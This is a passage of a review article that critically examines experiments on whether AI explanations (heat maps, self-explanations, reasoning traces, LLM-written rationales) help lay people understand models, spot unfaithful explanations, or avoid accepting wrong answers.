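| Learn how a model tells similar classes apart | Yes, in two studies |
| Understand why a model confuses similar classes | No, in three studies |
| Recognise everyday objects | No convincing evidence |
| Identify similar birds or dogs, or diagnose medical images | Mostly not |
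| Learn to classify images, with maps as training feedback | Yes, in two studies |

Müller's explanation is that a heat map shows only where the important areas are. That is enough to reveal that a classifier relies on snow instead of wolves. It doesn't help someone estimate a person's age from a photograph, because the viewer already knows where the wrinkles are and has to work out what age they indicate.

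Whether maps helped also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, they mostly helped when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it had used the wrong part of the image. They helped with tasks about the image only when the model was right, because they could then direct people to useful evidence.

Even for finding faults, maps have limited benefit. In one experiment that Müller describes, they helped people judge models that relied on misleading cues, but not models trained on wrongly labelled data or models with scrambled weights. In those last two cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and look only at the predicted labels. A patient who sees one map of her own scan is also much less able to find faults than a tester who can compare many maps.

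### Predicting a chatbot from its own explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a counterfactual test with people and language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. For example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and participants had to predict whether it would still say so if somebody changed the Oscars' size, shape and weight to match real pins.

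The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and Hong and Roth don't report whether this difference is statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but it was much larger than the increase in accuracy.

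Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

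The language models seemed to benefit much more than the people did. With GPT-4's explanations, average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two model judges and 17 for the stronger. But the model judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The explanations made the models guess more often, which raised their scores even if their guesses were no more reliable.

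On follow-up questions that added a relevant fact, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 81.8% with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, largely because it declined fewer questions. It guessed on 67.4% of the questions before seeing the explanations and 94.8% afterwards, while its accuracy when it guessed fell slightly, from 89.4% to 86.3%. If it had tossed a coin for every question it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen only from about 77% to 84%. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 76% to 82%.

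Applying the same correction to all the follow-up questions roughly halves the average gains, to about 15 points for the weaker judge and 9 for the stronger one. Both gains are still well above the 2 points for people, although people answered only a subset of the questions. On that subset, the model judges' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. Scores such as Normalized Simulatability Gain, which the researchers calculated with language models as predictors, may therefore greatly overstate how much a person would learn.

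### What people read into an accurate explanation

A completely accurate explanation can still leave someone with a false belief. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from medical measurements. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful.

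Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart ranked the measurements by overall importance. A coloured map showed how the prediction for one person would change with two measurements. A counterfactual statement named changes that would have produced a "low risk" result. The fourth was the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart might show that glucose was the most important measurement, but it could not show whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk, because its bars had no direction.

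When the explanation stated the answer, people were right 85% of the time with the coloured map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual statement and 50% with the full model. They did much worse when it did not. Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. With the coloured map, people tended to conclude that the two measurements it displayed were the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. Similarly, in the lender example with a fifth income band, a borrower who correctly reads that a higher income would have got her the loan could conclude that the lender mainly looks at income.

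Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads, but their data only partly support this. The bar chart and the coloured map were easier to understand than the counterfactual statement and led to more unsupported conclusions. However, the full model was as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy formats. Participants may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer". On average, they chose it fewer than two times out of eight, though it was correct four times.

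People who scored well on understanding what an explanation stated were not significantly better at recognising what it left out. For the bar chart and the full model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than people who realised that the explanation could not answer the question.

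## Can lay people tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

Lay people usually rate unfaithful explanations almost as highly as faithful ones when they see only one kind. They sometimes notice an explanation that looks wrong, such as a heat map that marks a wall instead of a face. But many unfaithful explanations look fine, like the lender's "your income is too low."

Researchers can test whether people notice unfaithful explanations by keeping a model's answers the same and changing only the explanations. If people notice, they should rate the unfaithful explanations lower or rely less on the model.

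### Heat maps that mark the wrong place

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,058 people recruited online. Participants guessed strangers' ages from photographs. Some also saw a model's guess, and three groups saw a heat map with it. The guesses came from the same model in all three groups, but the maps did not:

- The *strong* map was made from that model with Integrated Gradients. It mostly marked the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face.
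- The *spurious* map came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- The *random* map consisted of blobs near the edge of the photograph, drawn without any model.

| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
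| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Model's guess and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Model's guess and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Model's guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate, but the maps made no significant difference. The maps also made no significant difference to trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. But the estimate was uncertain enough that random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's than no map did, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss of trust.

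The ratings are hard to interpret because a single question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Someone might have given a blob in a corner a high mark just because it was easy to see.

Some participants noticed the problem. One person who saw random maps wrote that the model did a "poor job recognizing face or features", but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct. This was defensible, since the guesses came from the better model. Participants also had little need for the map because they could compare each guess with the face in front of them, whereas a borrower has no similar way to check a credit decision.

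### Empty and invented reasons

A written explanation can be unfaithful without containing anything obviously wrong. It may not even need to contain a real reason to persuade people. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copy machine to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copy machine. The two reasons worked about equally well only for this small request, not when she had 20 pages to copy.

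In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a diet app. They call an explanation *placebic* if it has the form of a reason but gives no information. For example, one version of the app asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A second described how it used the details to calculate calorie needs, and a third gave no explanations.

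Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got placebic ones and ten got informative ones. At lunch the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The median answer to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with informative ones.

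These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT. Besides giving an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", the placebic version promised that the user would get the best result from the recommended meal. Some of the people who chose the salad may have responded to that promise rather than to the word "since".

The experiment also doesn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Eiband and colleagues compared detailed text with empty text, and because the app was a mock-up with no working recommender, even the detailed text described calculations that never took place. They suggest that future experiments include a group that gets empty, or "placebic", explanations, because comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of getting any explanation at all.

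Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, went further and used invented explanations. Eighty people heard clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and decided whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI and could change their answers. The researchers set the predictions to be right exactly half the time. Forty of the participants also saw what the researchers call a *bogus explanation* with each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why.

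Of the 40 participants who saw invented reasons, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions. We would expect the opposite if invented reasons persuade people, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the bogus explanations made people less likely to switch. On average, both groups switched on only 8% of the songs where the AI disagreed with them. Participants in the explanation group had also taken longer over their first answers and got more of them right (70% against 63%) before seeing any explanations, so they may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

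Participants' comments on the explanations are more informative. Of the 23 who commented on whether the explanations were plausible, only two said they were not. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that they contradicted each other. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. On a trust questionnaire that 31 people completed, with a scale from −2 to 2, both groups gave negative scores, but the group with bogus explanations was slightly less negative (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55).

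*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an online experiment with 162 people, found a clearer effect on stated trust. Participants used an unreliable system for a task whose answers they could hardly judge themselves. Those who got potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the predictions. Eurovision songs are easier to judge, since most people can form an opinion after 20 seconds of music. Neither experiment included a group with faithful explanations, so they don't show whether people react differently to faithful and unfaithful ones.

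### One explanation or several

People may do better if they can compare explanations. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions came from OpenAI language models, which the researchers told to explain their suggestions in some cases and to give deliberately false explanations in others.

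Participants first rated each response separately. Most agreed that they trusted the assistant, with average scores close to 4 out of 5, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. When they then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the deliberately false explanations significantly lower.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading explanations by comparison but are poor at spotting one shown alone. The first finding is less certain than the second. The researchers acknowledge that they only assumed the other explanations were faithful. Some of the false explanations also referred to randomly chosen examples, and participants said that irrelevant information made a response less trustworthy, so they may have ranked the responses by relevance without recognizing that any were false. A chatbot user or a borrower normally gets one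 explanation, so rating explanations separately is closer to everyday use.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, also showed people two explanations at once, and gave them the information to check both. The setting was a series of 20 conversations about a model's predictions of credit or diabetes risk. For each of the user's questions, raters saw one answer built from a fixed template and one written by a language model. They also saw the explanation data behind the answers, such as SHAP scores. The raters were 9 AI experts and 11 lay people from the researchers' personal networks. Their average ratings, out of 5, were:

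| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay people: template | Lay people: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factually correct, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the language model's answers more plausible than the templates, but the experts rated them as less accurate, while the lay people rated them as slightly more accurate. These ratings don't establish that fluent writing fooled the lay people, because the difference in their accuracy ratings was not significant (p = 0.42) and the two groups gave the language model almost the same marks for accuracy overall, 3.82 and 3.79. They disagreed mainly about the templates, which were sometimes technical and clumsy. Lay people may have marked the templates down because they couldn't follow them.

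The SHAP answers are the best test because the language model made identifiable mistakes in them, sometimes misreading which direction of a bar chart meant a higher risk. Experts marked these answers down sharply. Lay people also rated them lower than the templates, but the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.09), and they still preferred the language model's answers overall.

Even the experts' ratings are not a reliable measure of accuracy. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement among raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on factual correctness was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people, even though the calculation used only the three raters in each group who agreed most.

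### Finding the sentence that mattered

A reasoning trace looks like a person's working, so a reader might expect to see which step led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They used traces that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school maths problems. To find out which sentences influenced a later one, they took four steps:

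1. They picked a target sentence in the trace.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else, including the original maths problem.
3. They had the model write the next sentence again.
4. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original target, on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers left out the cases in between.

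In symbols, the target sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the maths problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always produced the most probable continuation, so only the deletion could change the result. The researchers never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write it again.

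In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose among four earlier sentences:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

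As a hint, participants also saw how the new sentence began after the deletion: "So first, maybe I should find ..." Most readers would probably choose B because it contains the 60 metres, but the correct answer is C.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions, and the best performers earned a bonus. Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science background, more education or more AI experience did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question.

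Agreement among participants did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so something in those traces drew people to the wrong sentences.

### Does deleting filler reveal a reason?

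Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in a trace differs from the process that produced it. But the sprint example makes it unclear what the deletions measure. "Let me break this down step by step" gives no reason to believe that a sprint is 60 metres long. Sentence B does, but the model can do without it because the maths problem, which stays in the model's input, gives the same number. Occlusion missed the eyes in the face example for the same reason.

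Other questions printed in the paper show how varied the correct answers are:

| Target sentence | Sentence whose deletion changed it | What the model wrote instead | Were most people right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | A calculation showing that 16 students remain | A check of what "remaining" means | Yes |
| "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A plan to work out Charleston's number first | No |
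| "Wait, is that right?" | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." | No |
| A question about whether a restarted download loses its progress | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." | No |

The first two deletions removed a number that the target uses, so it is natural to say that the target depended on the deleted sentences. In the third, the model had already worked out the price. With "Okay, let's see" deleted from 17 sentences earlier, it stated the total instead of questioning it. In the fourth, the deleted sentence announced that the model would break the problem down, and the model then announced this again. The researchers tried to avoid this effect by never deleting the last sentence before the target.

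A very small influence can also produce a completely different sentence. Suppose the model always picks the most probable continuation, and it gives one opening a probability of 31% and another 30%. If a deletion reverses that order, the model will write the second opening, and the test will record a clear dependence even though the probabilities barely changed.

Deleting filler therefore mostly measures the model's sensitivity to wording. It doesn't show that the filler was a reason for the answer, and Levy and colleagues didn't report whether the deletions changed the final answers. A useful comparison would replace the filler with a paraphrase, such as "I'll take this one step at a time". If the paraphrase changed the target as often as deletion did, the exact words would matter rather than the plan they describe. The researchers could also have given people the same task with solutions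 written by humans. People might be just as bad at judging which of another person's "hmm"s affected the next sentence.

The low scores are still a warning about reasoning traces. If "Okay, let's see" can determine whether a model rechecks its result, a reader who treats the phrase as empty will misjudge why the model did so. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating traces instead of taking them at face value, which is sensible even if their test understates readers' ability. But the test didn't measure whether people understand the arithmetic in a trace or can spot a mistake in it, so the 29% doesn't mean that they can't.

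### Why people feel they understand

An explanation can seem complete to someone who has learned very little from it. Psychologists call one form of this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiment by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and the drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

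One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a borrower who learns from a refusal letter that she needs to earn more could think she knows how the lender decides.

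Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion with explanations of an AI model. They showed people a table of loan applications with the model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default. Colours based on SHAP scores showed which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 did so online, and most reported no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

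| Rated after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made people in the online group feel they understood more, but they answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The supervised group did slightly better, averaging 2.85. Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings of their understanding, as in the original experiments, but made no significant difference online, where people spent less time on it. The online group's ratings fell substantially only after they saw the results, and ended up lower than at the start.

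Part of that last drop may be disappointment with a difficult test. People felt almost as confident after the test as before it, and this still matters because in everyday use nobody shows them their results. Chromik and colleagues did not vary the faithfulness of the explanations, so their experiment is only indirect evidence of whether people can detect unfaithful ones. But someone who already feels she understands a decision has little reason to question the explanation she got.

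People may also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already think. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) calls this *explanation confirmation bias*. A viewer decides which words or regions ought to matter, sees that the heat map marks the same ones, and concludes that the map is good. Herman warned of the same problem in 2017.

The evidence comes from a task in which people judged answers to questions about short texts. Pafla and colleagues first had 40 people answer the questions and explain their answers, sometimes by highlighting words in the text. They also made heat maps from a language model, using Integrated Gradients and one other method. These maps overlapped with the human highlights by only 16% to 24% on the researchers' measure. The researchers then showed each new participant one kind of highlighting, with about 15 people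 per kind, and told all of them that it came from an AI.

Participants rated the human highlights significantly more helpful than either kind of machine map, and 1.2 points higher than Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. They preferred an explanation that could not have been faithful to the supposed AI, because the human highlights contained no information about how any model had worked. Their ratings of overall trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the kinds of map.

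Confirmation bias would explain this preference, and the researchers admit to it themselves. When they checked the machine maps before the experiment, they were pleased if a map marked the words they would have marked and frustrated if it didn't. However, they never asked participants which words they expected to see. A simpler explanation is that human highlights made it easier to decide whether an answer was correct, because they draw attention to the relevant passage, while machine maps often scatter marks across the text. Simply highlighting the AI's answer in the text was about as helpful as the human highlights. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have each participant mark the text first, then compare ratings of maps that are equally useful for finding the answer but differ in how closely they match the participant's own marks.

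## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

People often accept an AI's answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong answers *over-reliance*. Most experiments on it vary whether the AI's answer is right and count how often people accept it, but they seldom measure whether the explanation is faithful. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, when the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, the explanation faithfully highlighted the snow it had relied on. Explanations that lead people to accept more wrong answers are therefore persuasive, but may or may not be faithful.

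According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

Whether this does any harm overall depends on how often the AI is right. If people have to choose between two answers, their accuracy is

Accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, r is the share of its right answers that people accept, and w is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 points. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 68% to 74%. With one that is right half the time, it stays at 65%, and with one that is right 30% of the time, it falls from 63% to 59%. An experiment that reports only overall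 accuracy can therefore miss over-reliance completely.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed a melanoma, which is a skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without the AI's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its normal accuracy. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others got a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or written reasons.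 The AI's help changed their accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The wrong prediction itself caused most of the loss. People lost 14.6 points when it came without an explanation, and another 6.5 when it came with written reasons. The additional loss was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035). Heat maps made almost no difference.

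Wrong AI answers can also mislead people in studies that don't vary the explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to it almost never declined, answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

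In the mole experiment, written reasons still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written reasons would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally against overall accuracy. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms.

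Although the losses in the table are larger than the gains, people seem to have resisted wrong advice somewhat better than right advice. They were right about 70% of the time without help. If the photographs with right advice and those with wrong advice were equally hard for them, right advice could correct at most 30 answers in 100, while wrong advice could spoil up to 70. On that assumption, written reasons produced about 45% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss.

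### Who wrote the reasons?

Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier to judge moles, then used GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, to explain the classifier's predictions. GPT-4V had no account of how the classifier had reached each prediction, so it was justifying decisions made by a different model.

In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label by writing that one half of the mole didn't match the other, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person who reads about an uneven border and then looks for one will probably find it.

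Three dermatologists scored the explanations for how well they fitted the photograph and how useful they were for a diagnosis, but nobody scored how well they matched the classifier's calculations. The heat maps did come from those calculations, and they misled people less than the written reasons did. But they also helped less when the classifier was right, and pictures differ from text in many other ways. The experiment therefore can't show whether faithful written reasons would have misled fewer people.

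The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered little. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among explanations that the dermatologists had scored as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have given its text a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have had a weaker effect.

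### Were doctors really better at resisting errors?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of two options. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written reasons raised it by 17.7, but this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation.

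The researchers conclude that medical knowledge protects doctors. Xu says in the Columbia article that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This is plausible and fits the finding that medical students followed the AI more than physicians did on the same task.

But if the physicians could diagnose only about one photograph in nine by themselves, a wrong suggestion could lower their accuracy by at most 11 or 12 percentage points. The lay people's accuracy could fall much further, because it started at about 70% on a question with two possible answers.

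The comparison with students has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues count a participant as "deferential" if the AI also got right every answer the participant got right. If the AI got two photographs wrong, a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong too, and could then be counted as deferential. The measure therefore mixes a lack of skill with a tendency to follow the AI. This may partly explain why deferential lay people were less accurate than others even before they saw the AI's suggestions (65.8% against 72.5%).

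Half of the participants made their own judgement before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI's judgement first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results are less clear. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among physicians who got written reasons, the share was 19 percentage points higher. Final accuracy didn't differ by order in either group. Seeing the AI's judgement first may well make people more deferential, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

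### Answers that people can't check

A person who can solve a problem doesn't need an explanation to judge the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high school graduates who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

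There were about 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separate argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. The figures below are percentages:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
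| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The abstract calls reasoning traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", because they increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. That is stronger than the data. Every kind of explanation raised the share of correct judgements. The full trace led people to accept about 15 points more of the right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, which imply a rise of about two points for wrong answers.)

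Palod and colleagues also measure *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. The paper's introduction nevertheless reports that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Its own table shows lower false trust with both, and the main text contains no significance tests.

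The case for showing both sides is also weaker than the paper suggests. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only format that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but in their table the summary did so too. Arguments for and against did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 points below the group without explanations, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Chance alone often produces 7-point differences in samples of that size. The 14-point rise in acceptance of right answers with a one-sided argument is less likely to be due to chance.

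The one-sided argument is still the most worrying format. People accepted wrong answers most often with it, and they also rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (helpful in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the full trace). But DeepSeek V3 wrote the argument after a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered. Reasoning traces aren't always faithful, but they come from the model that gave the answer.

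SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that, in a second experiment from 2026, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave fluent explanations and 37.5% when it gave only a probability that its answer was right. The researchers, Cohen, Kraus and two colleagues, first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August they posted a revision that dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not significant (p = 0.055). That is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect may be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

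### Reasons for rejecting an idea

People who screen ideas have no correct answers to check their decisions against. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 participants decided which of 48 real entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity should go to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

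These participants were not a typical lay audience. Lane and colleagues count 72 of them as experts, mostly because of their ties to MIT Solve. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls the other 156 non-experts, although Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the participants as experienced evaluators. The main effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

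People who saw any AI recommendation were 9 points more likely to reject an entry than people who worked alone. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, people followed it 12 points more often with a rationale than without one if the criterion was a matter of opinion, but about equally often if the criterion was factual.

The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions, which the researchers judged by comparison with an independent panel of experts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that rationales brought no further improvement. In a later version, which Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, and people who read rationales rejected more entries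 that the panel would have kept. The versions disagree about whether AI with a rationale is better than no AI, but in both, rationales made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

A rejection counts as "wrong" in this experiment if it disagrees with a panel's judgment. Experts can misjudge an early idea, so the result is less clear-cut than a missed melanoma. Lane and colleagues describe the rationales as plausible narratives that fit GPT-4's output, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning.

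The later version concludes that the rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Mouse-click data in the earlier paper complicate this. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, people who clicked more on its recommendations were more likely to overrule them, particularly if there was a rationale. Close reading may expose bad reasons, or people who already disagree may look for material to support their view.

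### An experiment in which persuasive wording barely mattered

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should lead people to accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time.

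For each task, one group saw only the prediction. For the other groups, the researchers had GPT-4o explain its prediction in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants couldn't answer until it was complete. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and slightly but not significantly more often with mildly persuasive ones. The increase shrank with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Those explanations also made people much slower to decide.

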